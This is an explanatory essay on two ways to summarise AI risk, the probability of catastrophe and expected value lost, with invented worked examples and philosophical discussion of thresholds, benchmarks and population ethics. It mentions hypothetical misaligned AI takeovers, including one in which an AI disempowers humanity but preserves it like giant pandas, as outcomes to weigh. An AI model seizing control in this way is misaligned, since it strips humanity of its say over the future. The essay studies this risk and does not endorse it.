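# Probability of catastrophe and expected value lost as measures of AI risk

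## Two ways to summarise the same uncertainty

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could leave the world lastingly worse off, but they disagree about how likely that is and how bad it would be. Two measures can each summarise such a view as a single number. The probability of catastrophe is the chance that the outcome is worse than a stated cut-off. Expected value lost is the average share of the future's value that would be lost across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Only the first measure depends on the cut-off, so the same set of beliefs can give a probability of catastrophe of 15% or 70% while the expected value lost stays at 44%.

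AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, and how much that matters depends on how capable the system is and how much control it has.

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values control the future. It need not kill everyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a misaligned AI, far more capable than any human, that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but preserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas.

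An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had, though philosophers have proposed several rival definitions. The panda world counts, and so does a permanent global totalitarian regime, even if AI had no part in it. An AI takeover might, in principle, not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that AI systems without feelings might replace humanity and then create large numbers of beings with very good lives.

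### Where the measures came from

Expected value is by far the older idea. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked it out in letters of 1654 about how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game, and decision theory, the study of rational choice, later built on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average. Each possible outcome, which in the case of AI risk is a whole future, gets a number for how good it is and is weighted by its probability given the act. The act with the highest average is the one to choose.

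In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used expected value lost to argue for reducing the probability of catastrophe. He estimated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives if computers can host minds, and more than ten trillion if only biological humans count. Reducing the risk of never settling it matters even more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices could plausibly shift the date of settlement by years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, the instruction to maximise expected utility simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!"

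Treating the two measures as interchangeable assumes that catastrophe destroys nearly all possible value and survival delivers nearly all of it. If survival might deliver only a third or two thirds of that value, minimising the probability of catastrophe leaves part of the expected loss unaddressed.

A decade later, Bostrom (2012) wrote in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that the seriousness of a risk depends on its scope (how many people it affects, up to all future generations), its severity (how badly it affects them) and its probability. A risk is existential if its severity is at least "crushing" and its scope includes all or almost all future generations. Once a risk meets both conditions, probability is the natural thing left to report, and the same paper proposes Maxipok, a rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

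By probability, Bostrom means roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. It is not a frequency, since nobody can rerun history. In this sense, an empty cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Expected value lost also depends on probabilities, and writers differ over what kind to use. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) propose defining existential catastrophe in terms of expected value because "potential isn't binary", and they mean objective probabilities.

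The probability of catastrophe from AI is informally called "p(doom)". The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term, in a sceptical 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, where he wondered why people so consistently overestimated the number. The term reached newspapers in 2023, when well-known AI researchers began to give their own figures after OpenAI released its model GPT-4.

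By 2024, "p(doom)" covered many different events. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of them: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die soon after someone builds human-level AI, and that we die soon after someone builds superintelligence. A reader's comment under the essay describes two people who both think AI will very probably disempower humanity, but aren't much worried that it will kill everyone. One counts disempowerment as doom and reports 90%. The other counts only extinction, reports 5%, and concludes that building AI is worth the risk. Their percentages are far apart even though they nearly agree on the facts. They disagree about whether disempowerment is an acceptable outcome of building AI, and the percentages don't show that.

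### The loss fraction and its curve

To compare the measures properly, we need a scale that covers every possible future. We can give a benchmark future the value 1, but all the numbers will depend on which benchmark we choose. A convenient way to set the zero point is Greaves's proposal to define the value of humanity's future as whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. A future with value 0 is then no better than immediate, painless extinction.

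The loss fraction, *L*, is the share of the benchmark's value that a future lacks. If a future has value *V* on this scale, then *L* = 1 − *V*. *L* is 0 for the benchmark, 1 for a worthless future, and more than 1 for a future worse than nothing, such as one full of suffering.

*L* is assigned to a complete future, seen as if from its end. This matters when an event's consequences are still open. Greaves imagines a worldwide totalitarian takeover, made possible by AI, that looks permanent. People living just after it could not be certain that it was permanent, and if the regime soon collapsed, most of the future's value might survive. On the scale used here, the future where the regime lasts and the one where it falls are separate, with very different loss fractions, and the probabilities reflect the uncertainty about which will happen.

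A future counts as a catastrophe if its loss fraction *L* is at least a chosen threshold *t*. The probability of catastrophe, P(*L* ≥ *t*), is the total probability of all such futures. Expected value lost, E[*L*], is the sum over all futures of each future's probability times its loss fraction.

The two are closely related. Take one future with a loss fraction of 0.6 and slide the threshold up from 0 to 1. The future counts as a catastrophe at every threshold up to 0.6 and at none above it. So the stretch of thresholds over which it counts has length 0.6, which is just its loss fraction. This holds for any future with a loss between 0 and 1. Now average over all the futures, weighting each by its probability. The average loss fraction is E[*L*], and at each threshold the average of "counts" (1) and "does not count" (0) is the probability of catastrophe at that threshold. Therefore

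E[*L*] = ∫₀¹ P(*L* ≥ *t*) d*t*

If some futures are worse than nothing, the integral has to run on past 1 to take in their extra loss.

If we plot the probability of catastrophe against the threshold, the curve never rises as the threshold increases, because a higher threshold can't make more futures count as catastrophes. Anyone who states a p(doom) and defines doom has given one point on this curve. The expected value lost is the area under the curve.

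### An invented example with six futures

Suppose someone divides the possible futures into six kinds. The probabilities and values below are made up to show the arithmetic and are not a forecast.

| Future | Probability | Value | Loss fraction | Contribution to expected value lost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover with nothing of value | 10% | 0 | 1 | 10.00 points | 23% |
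| Oppressive permanent regime | 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.75 points | 11% |
| Mediocre lock-in | 35% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 21.00 points | 47% |
| Resources split between good and poor uses | 20% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 8.00 points | 18% |
| Disaster, then recovery | 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 points | 1% |
| Near-best future | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All futures | 100% | | | 44.25 points | 100% |

Lock-in is the point at which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. A mediocre lock-in leaves the future decent but stuck well short of what it could have been. A near-best future achieves almost all the value that could feasibly be achieved. For simplicity, we use it as the benchmark and set its value to 1.

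The middle rows correspond to outcomes discussed in the literature. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) argues that even if we survive, we will probably get only a small fraction of the possible value, which would make the table's 0.4 generous. MacAskill and Assadi argue that if groups with different values divide up the resources of space, as in the split future, the result could be worth anything from about nothing to everything, depending on how much of those resources goes to the groups that use them best.

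The probability of catastrophe under these beliefs depends on how much value must be lost for an outcome to count as a catastrophe. If the threshold is 90%, only the takeover and the oppressive regime count, and the probability is 15%. At 50%, the mediocre lock-in also counts, and the probability is 50%. At 10%, the split future counts too, and the probability is 70%. A listener who heard these three probabilities from three people would think one was a moderate and another a pessimist, even though all three could hold the same beliefs.

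The whole curve is a staircase with five steps:

| Threshold | Futures that count as catastrophes | Probability of catastrophe | Area under this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 5% | All but the near-best | 80% | 4.00 points |
| Above 5%, up to 40% | Takeover, regime, mediocre lock-in, split | 70% | 24.50 points |
| Above 40%, up to 60% | Takeover, regime, mediocre lock-in | 50% | 10.00 points |
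| Above 60%, up to 95% | Takeover, regime | 15% | 5.25 points |
| Above 95%, up to 100% | Takeover | 10% | 0.50 points |

The areas add up to 44.25 points, the same total as before. An expected value lost of 44.25% means that, on average, these futures are as bad as a lottery with a 44.25% chance of a worthless future and a 55.75% chance of the benchmark. It does not mean that any particular event has a 44.25% chance of happening.

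If every possible future were worth either nothing or the full benchmark, the staircase would have a single flat step, and its height would equal its area. The expected value lost would then equal the probability of catastrophe, whatever the threshold. The two measures differ when some futures fall in between, and here such futures account for much of the expected value lost. Takeover, which most people picture when they hear "doom", accounts for about 23% of that loss, while the mediocre lock-in accounts for about 47%. The lock-in is much less bad than takeover, but it is three and a half times as probable.

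Moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to the near-best future raises expected value by one point, while moving it from mediocre lock-in raises expected value by 0.6 of a point. The better target depends on how easy each outcome is to prevent, which the table doesn't cover, so the table doesn't show that mediocre lock-in deserves twice the effort.

### What each number leaves out

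The probability of catastrophe leaves out how severe each outcome is, whether or not the outcome counts as a catastrophe. If the threshold stays at 90% but the mediocre lock-in turns out to be worth 0.9 instead of 0.4, the expected value lost drops from 44.25% to 26.75%, while the probability of catastrophe stays at 15%.

Near the threshold, the probability of catastrophe has the opposite problem, because a small change in an outcome's value can change it a lot. If catastrophe means losing at least 60% of the value, the mediocre lock-in only just counts. Raising its value from 0.40 to 0.45 cuts the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 15%, but changes the expected value lost by less than two percentage points. Anyone who tracks p(doom) over time could see it swing like this without having learned much about the world.

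We can infer very little about the expected value lost from a single catastrophe probability. Suppose we know only that there is a 15% chance of losing at least 90% of the value, and that no future is worse than nothing or better than the benchmark. If the bad futures lose exactly 90% and the others lose nothing, the expected value lost is 13.5%. If the bad futures lose everything and the others lose just under 90%, it is nearly 91.5%. Knowing the probabilities of 15%, 50% and 70% at the three thresholds narrows the range to between 33% and 59.5%.

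To state a probability of catastrophe, however, a person only has to judge which futures count as catastrophic. Expected value lost requires a judgement of *how much* worse one future is than another, and the answer can depend on that judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. The walker most prefers being dry without an umbrella, then being dry with one, then getting wet. If these outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the values are 8, 4 and 2, leaving it at home does, 4.4 against 4. The order of preference is the same in both cases, and only the sizes of the gaps differ. People who can rank futures but cannot agree on the gaps may still be able to agree on a probability of catastrophe.

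Expected value lost leaves out the shape of the distribution. A future that is certain to lose 44.25% of the benchmark's value has the same expected value lost as a gamble with a 44.25% chance of losing everything and otherwise no loss. If a catastrophe means losing at least 90% of the value, the certain loss has no chance of catastrophe and the gamble has a 44.25% chance. At a threshold of 40%, the order reverses, because the certain loss is always a catastrophe and the gamble's chance is still 44.25%. An expected value lost of 44.25% is compatible with any chance from zero to about 49% of losing 90% or more.

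Whether this is a defect is disputed. The orthodox reply is that a dislike of gambling should already be reflected in the values assigned to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the thought to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a pauper cannot, even though the odds and prizes are the same, because the first few thousand ducats matter far more to the pauper than the next few thousand. If outcomes are measured by what they are worth to each person, the average can correctly guide both choices.

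MacAskill and Assadi use a similar gamble at the scale of civilisations. One option guarantees what they call common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion happy and free people at any one time, on a flourishing Earth or beyond it. The other gives a 0.1% chance of some even better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Their common-sense intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify the gamble. Someone who accepts that intuition and goes by expected value must value common-sense utopia at least a thousandth as much as the best possible future, however good that future is.

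Some people would still prefer the certain loss to the gamble, or the reverse, after fixing the values, because they object to averaging itself. Greaves allows for this, since a person who favours another decision theory can replace the expectation with that theory's way of valuing uncertain prospects. They would still need the whole curve, because the area alone cannot distinguish the two prospects.

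## Where the line for catastrophe is drawn

Human extinction is the simplest place to draw the line. Cotton-Barratt and Ord start there, defining an existential catastrophe as an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They like this definition because it marks a natural division and is easy to understand. But it misses some outcomes that seem about as bad. Attempts to include them led first to definitions based on lost potential and then to ones based on lost expected value.

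### Extinction

Even extinction needs a careful definition. Greaves settles on the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. Only premature extinction can be a catastrophe, since humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down. The end of *Homo sapiens* as a species need not be a catastrophe if our descendants have evolved or engineered themselves into something else, whether or not they still live on Earth.

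The wording affects how an AI takeover is classified. Suppose a misaligned AI kills every human and then runs a lasting civilisation of its own. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but, as *Beyond Existential Risk* notes, a civilisation that humans started would continue. Bostrom writes of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would survive, so the takeover would be an existential catastrophe only if it ruined the future in some other way. Under Greaves's wording, the classification depends on whether the AI is sentient. Anyone who gives a probability of "extinction from AI" should therefore specify what would die out.

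The larger problem is that the future can be ruined long before humanity goes extinct. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example A, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to stop any rebellion, and nobody can escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades, and the last humans die. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe. But the regime had already done most of the damage, and something would have killed the remaining humans sooner or later.

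Greaves adds cases in which the date of extinction might not change. A nuclear war or a pandemic could leave a small population living at subsistence level for good. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

### Lost potential

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers these cases. It includes risks that threaten either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction ...". Under this definition, the catastrophe in Example A comes when the regime takes over. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), still uses the definition.

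Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes. The first is premature extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that are feasible. The third is flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". The fourth is subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes permanently wrong.

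An observer could recognise extinction or stagnation without deciding what makes a future good. Recognising flawed realisation requires that judgement, because "dismally" means that humanity achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. Bostrom's example is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so arguably nobody enjoys the wealth. To classify that future, we have to estimate its value and compare it with a threshold, for which the definition gives no number.

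Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that under the descriptive classes, a civilisation could live happily on Earth until the sun dies and still count as having suffered an existential catastrophe because it never spread to other stars. Bostrom accepts that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition. One might even be good if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

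In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortens the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This covers extinction, which would leave no potential. Ord writes that losing our potential means getting "locked into a bad set of futures": a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. He deliberately leaves the threshold vague. An outcome counts as a catastrophe only if very little potential remains, but it can still leave a remote chance of recovery.

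The definition now depends on what "potential" means, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example B shows why that is hard to define. In it, a totalitarian regime again takes control of the Earth, but this time humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out the kind of event we wanted to prevent. If it is one, and humanity later escapes and recovers, then a supposedly permanent loss was temporary.

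Greaves uses a similar case, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", to test different meanings of "catastrophe". In it, a global dictatorship is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it.

Perhaps our potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. In that case the dictatorship has hardly reduced it, because the 1% chance keeps an excellent future possible. Greaves thinks this reading might fail even without the 1% chance, since strictly speaking, perhaps nothing ever becomes impossible. A quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity down to the last atom. To exclude such fanciful possibilities and count only realistic ones, we would need to know how probable they are.

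On another reading, our potential is how well the future would go, on average, if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this too. Many existential catastrophes, such as permanent dictatorship, are worrying because humanity would not act well, and a measure that assumes ideal behaviour leaves them out.

A definition that handles the escape hatch has to reflect large shifts of probability from good futures to bad ones. Expected value is the standard measure that does so. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value, and that talking about expected value directly is less confusing.

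### Lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed such a definition in 2015, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value". In Example B, the takeover counts because it removes most of the expected value, whether or not humanity escapes later. If the hope of escape then disappears, most of the remaining expected value is lost, which is a second existential catastrophe. An escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", a large gain in expected value.

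The two catastrophes can be very unequal. Suppose the future has an expected value of 80 units before the takeover, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and there is a 1% chance of an escape that would restore all 80 units. The takeover cuts the expected value from 80 to 0.8, and the loss of hope then cuts it from 0.8 to zero. Each event destroys at least 99% of the remaining expected value, so both count as catastrophes, but the takeover destroys 99 times as much value.

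We also have to choose whether to judge the loss with hindsight (*ex post*) or by the probabilities beforehand (*ex ante*). Greaves illustrates the trouble with hindsight by imagining someone who helps a stranger across the road. The small delay changes which people are later born, and a century afterwards this leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover, so helping the stranger counts as an existential catastrophe *ex post*.

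Greaves finds this a little strange but not a decisive objection. Refusing to help could just as easily have led to disaster, so nobody has a reason to spend money on preventing the good deed. We could exclude the case by counting only the harm in the event itself, but that would also exclude extinction, since most of the harm of extinction is the loss of the future. Or we could count only harm that was reasonably predictable, which is close to measuring the loss of expected value.

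The probability of existential catastrophe depends on whether an event is judged before or after its outcome is known. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a totalitarian takeover. If it happens, humanity has a 40% chance of escaping with its prospects fully restored, and otherwise the future is worthless. Judged before the outcome is known, the takeover destroys 60% of the future's expected value. If the line is set at a 50% loss, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, and the probability of one is 10%. With hindsight, the takeover counts only if it lasts, so the probability is 6%. The takeover risk lowers expected value by 6% either way.

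### How large a fraction?

Greaves turns the idea into an inequality. Let *V* be the value of the future and E[*V*] its expected value on the present evidence. Let E[*V*; *C*] be the expected value if we suppose that an event *C* happens, and let *X* be the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[*V*] − E[*V*; *C*] > *α* (E[*V*] − E[*V*; *X*])

The left side is the value lost if the event happens. The bracket on the right is the value lost if extinction happens, and *α* is a large fraction, less than 1. An event is an existential catastrophe if it is nearly as bad as extinction, or worse, and *α* determines what "nearly" means. If the loss from extinction would be 80 units, the loss from an event must exceed 72 units when *α* is 90%, but only 40 when *α* is 50%.

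Greaves suggests setting *α* at perhaps 90%, but says 50% would also be reasonable. Both figures are arbitrary, which Greaves thinks is desirable because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. But the choice can matter a lot. A regime expected to preserve 30% of the future's value loses 70% of it, so it is an existential catastrophe if *α* is 50% but not if *α* is 90%. A similar question of degree had already caused a dispute about the words "drastically less" in a survey on AI risk.

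The test also assumes that extinction would be extremely bad, and some people deny this. They may think that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, or that humans do other animals more harm than good. Many of them would still call a permanent totalitarian regime a catastrophe, but they would have to judge it by a standard other than extinction.

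There is a further trap in comparing *α* with the threshold *t* used earlier to define the probability of catastrophe. Both are fractions, but *t* is a share of the benchmark's value, while *α* is a share of the value we currently expect. In the invented example with six futures, the benchmark is worth 1 and the expected value is 0.5575. The mediocre lock-in is worth 0.4. It therefore loses 60% of the benchmark's value, but only 28% of the expected value. Here are all the futures that fall short of the benchmark:

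| Future | Value | Share of the benchmark lost | Share of current expected value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover with nothing of value | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Oppressive permanent regime | 0.05 | 95% | 91% |
| Mediocre lock-in | 0.4 | 60% | 28% |
| Resources split between good and poor uses | 0.6 | 40% | None (a gain of 8%) |
| Disaster, then recovery | 0.95 | 5% | None (a gain of 70%) |

With the line at 50%, the probability of catastrophe is 50% if we measure losses against the benchmark and 15% if we measure them against current expectations. Cotton-Barratt and Ord notice a version of this difference when they remark that Bostrom's definition compares us with the most optimistic future we could reach. Strangely, measuring from current expectations also leads pessimists to count fewer mediocre outcomes as catastrophes, because the less they expect from the future, the less they lose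 if it turns out mediocre.

### Bad events and bad news

To apply Greaves's inequality, we suppose that an event happens, rather than wait for it and see how far the expected value falls. Waiting would be simpler, but it doesn't work with the kind of probability Greaves prefers, which measures how strongly an evaluator's evidence supports each possibility. After extinction, no evaluator would be left to revise anything, and a dictatorship could be permanent without anyone outside it having evidence that it was.

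There are two ways to suppose that an event happens. *Conditioning* on it means discarding every possible world where it doesn't happen and scaling up the probabilities of the rest to total 100%. People do this when they learn from evidence. *Imaging* on it means moving the probability of each world where it doesn't happen to the worlds that would have resulted if the event had happened, with earlier history unchanged. Imaging takes account only of what the event would cause, while conditioning also takes account of anything else the event is evidence for.

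Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case separates them. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, which only its inner core knows. Later, everyone else finds out. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and the discovery is only terrible news about it.

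Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the two methods treat the discovery. People initially think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. A permanent regime, like extinction, leaves a future worth 0, and a temporary one leaves a future worth 100. If the regime is permanent, there is a 50% chance that people will find convincing evidence that it is. If it is temporary, there is a 0.1% chance that they will find equally convincing but misleading evidence that it is permanent.

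| Possible world | Probability at first | After conditioning on the discovery of evidence | After imaging on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, evidence found | 5% | 98.2% | 10% |
| Permanent, no evidence found | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Temporary, misleading evidence found | 0.09% | 1.8% | 90% |
| Temporary, no evidence found | 89.91% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected value | 90 | 1.8 | 90 |

Conditioning on the discovery cuts the expected value by 98%, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe even when *α* is 90%. Imaging leaves the expected value unchanged, because finding evidence does not make a regime permanent. In the worlds where the regime was temporary, it remains temporary, and people have found misleading evidence. Imaging rules out the inference that if people had found such evidence, the regime would probably have been permanent all along, because that inference runs backwards from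 an effect to its cause.

The same distinction appears in Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a second box that contains a small, certain prize. A very reliable predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Taking one box is excellent evidence that the large prize is there, but can't cause it to be there. Conditioning on your choice therefore favours taking one box, while imaging on it favours taking both.

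Greaves prefers imaging, but doubts that conditioning would lead anyone to waste resources in this case. People plausibly couldn't make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. The distinction still matters when p(doom) rises. If a safety test shows that a widely used AI system is misaligned, the probability of catastrophe may jump, even though the test result might help people prevent one.

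Both methods have trouble with catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and people have known this ever since, then supposing in 2023 that it took over does not change the expected value, so the inequality shows no loss. One reply is to use the evidence people had before the takeover.

Another approach, taken by Cotton-Barratt and Ord, is to use objective chances and look for a large fall in expected value over time. The chances would have to come from theories of large-scale events, because the future may already be settled at the level of particles. Greaves's example is President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves leans towards evidence and imaging instead, because it is hard to say which level of theory should supply the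 chances. Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent, which matters for disasters followed by recovery.

### The case for keeping a line

Under a strict expected-value definition, deciding whether an event is a catastrophe requires estimating how good the future will be with and without it. Estimating the probability of catastrophe then takes much the same inputs as estimating expected value lost, plus an arbitrary cut-off. The probability is easier to estimate only when the important outcomes are far from the cut-off. A worthless future can be classified without a careful value scale, but a future that might be worth 40% or 60% of what we expected can't.

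Arepo prefers to use expected value throughout. Categories suit things that differ in kind, such as plants and animals, but most setbacks to civilisation differ mainly in size, as mountains and hills do. If "unrecoverable" means only that recovery is unlikely, it is unclear how unlikely recovery must be, and on some assumptions we might already be in an unrecoverable state. In Arepo's model, even the 2008 financial crisis has some chance of contributing to premature extinction.

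A line based on concrete harm avoids these judgements. By one common standard, a disaster that kills 10 million people or does 10 trillion dollars of economic damage is a global catastrophe. Arepo notes that Covid-19 would qualify, since it probably killed over 20 million people and cost more than 10 trillion dollars. But the world economy is about two and a half times as large as it was 20 years ago, so the same dollar loss is now a proportionally smaller disaster. The death toll is also a poor guide to the long-run loss unless deadlier disasters do more lasting damage. That is plausible for extinction, but Arepo thinks the claim needs an argument for lesser disasters.

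One reason to keep a line for catastrophe anyway is that people understand it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord favour the expected-value definition for unusual cases but note that the rival definitions usually agree. They recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever accurate, because everyone knows what it means.

A line can also direct attention to the worst cases. Greaves suggests replacing some of a definition's evaluative language with a plain description of the events that matter most. The resulting definition is narrower, and people with other beliefs may think it leaves out something important, but it is more informative. Bostrom defends Maxipok on similar practical grounds, as a way of setting priorities when altruism is scarce. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, similarly argued that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false and should be judged by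 how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow.

The same commenter suspected that most lock-ins that keep us from the best outcomes would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. If so, they would count as existential catastrophes whether *α* was 50% or 90%, and the arbitrary choice of *α* would rarely matter. The commenter offered this as an intuition and allowed for exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

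People who disagree about what makes a future good may still agree about what to avoid. Bostrom gives several examples. The philosopher Robert Adams sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project, which an existential catastrophe would end or cripple. Others may object to such a catastrophe because it would frustrate many people's strongest preferences, or because we have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. Some religious believers may object to the destruction of God's creation. These people would disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be, and therefore about the expected value lost, but they could all support preventing it.

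Greaves is less sure that a purely descriptive definition helps. People with different values will either agree on which events count as catastrophes and disagree about how bad they are, or agree on how bad a catastrophe is and disagree about which events count. Neither is clearly better for discussion. For a treaty, though, it may be enough to agree on which events to prevent. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. That argument works best for extinction, because governments that hope to run a permanent world dictatorship may not agree that it is a catastrophe.

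## The value scale that expected loss needs

To say that a future "loses 40% of its value", we have to decide which future counts as 100%, which counts as zero, and where to place all the others on the scale. People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about these choices and so report different expected losses.

### The benchmark

Suppose, with invented numbers, that immediate extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 100. Advanced AI leads to a comfortable but limited future worth 40. Before anyone knew how AI would turn out, the expected value of the future was 50. Without advanced AI, the future would have been worth 25.

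| Benchmark | Value of the benchmark | The AI future, worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 100 | A loss of 60% |
| Future expected beforehand | 50 | A loss of 20% |
| Future without advanced AI | 25 | A gain of 60% |

If we define a catastrophe as losing half the value, this outcome is a catastrophe by the first benchmark and a great success by the last.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, uses the best feasible future as its benchmark. This means a future at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of what might happen, as judged by someone much better informed than we are. MacAskill and Moorhouse hold the benchmark fixed. If it rose whenever prospects improved, a policy that made every future better might not reduce the measured loss.

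Greaves's test for existential catastrophe uses the future expected before the event as its benchmark. That suits questions about a single event, but the benchmark changes whenever the forecasts do.

Someone deciding whether to build advanced AI would naturally compare the outcome with a future without it, but that future is not safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that other new technologies may threaten everyone. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

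The choice of benchmark changes the reported percentages but not the ranking of actions by expected loss, as long as everyone uses the same fixed benchmark. A policy that adds 5 units of expected value cuts the expected loss by 5 percentage points against a benchmark of 100 and by 20 points against a benchmark of 25. With either benchmark, it ranks above a policy that adds 4 units. A different benchmark can, however, change the ranking by probability of catastrophe, because it changes which futures count as catastrophes.

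### Zero, and futures worse than zero

MacAskill and Moorhouse set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and use gambles to define the values in between. A future is worth 0.6 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. On this scale, "40% of value lost" means getting a future worth 0.6 instead of the best feasible one.

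The definition assumes that we can compare any two prospects, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a very substantive assumption. Someone might take the gamble at an 80% chance of the best future, refuse it at 30%, and be unable to decide in between. That person could say only that the loss is between 20% and 70%.

Some futures are worse than extinction, so their loss fraction is above 1. How far above depends on the moral view. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustration, the worst feasible future scores −1 on two views and −10,000 on a third, so its loss fraction is 2 on the first two views and 10,001 on the third.

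Even a small chance of such a future can dominate the average. In the earlier example with six futures, the expected value lost was 44.25%. If one percentage point of probability moves from the worthless AI takeover to the worst feasible future, the expected loss rises to 45.25% when that future scores −1 and to about 10,044% when it scores −10,000. The chance of losing at least 90% of the value stays at 15% in both cases, because the takeover already counted as a catastrophe. Reporting a separate probability for futures worse than extinction would help, but that probability would be the same whether the worst future scored −1 or −10,000.

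*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that there is no limit to how bad a future could be. It imagines "Common-sense Infernotopia", a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A version with ten times as many victims seems many times worse, perhaps ten times worse, and adding more victims would always make it worse still.

If value has a low upper limit and no lower limit, survival may have negative expected value. Suppose one happy solar system is close to the upper limit. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, and someone could in principle fill all of them with suffering. If the chance of this were more than about one in 10²², the expected harm would outweigh all the good that survival could bring. Extinction would then be a gain, and Greaves's test of whether an event is nearly as bad as extinction would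 no longer make sense.

### Who counts

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its main theories disagree sharply about the futures that matter most for expected loss. For example, they disagree about how painless extinction compares with a small, happy future in a single solar system, or with a vast, mediocre one that fills every reachable galaxy but gets only a tenth of the possible value from its resources.

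| View | Painless extinction | Small, happy future | Vast, mediocre future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalist: add up everyone's wellbeing | Almost everything lost | Almost everything lost | 90% lost |
| Person-affecting: count only people who exist now | Bad, because they lose the rest of their lives | Very good, if they live to enjoy it | Good or bad depending on how they fare; its size adds nothing |
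| Suffering-focused: give priority to preventing suffering | Little or no loss | About as good as extinction if it has almost no suffering | Possibly the worst of the three |

Many people are surprised by how little value totalism assigns to the small future. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. On this view, the vast, mediocre future is worth two billion times as much.

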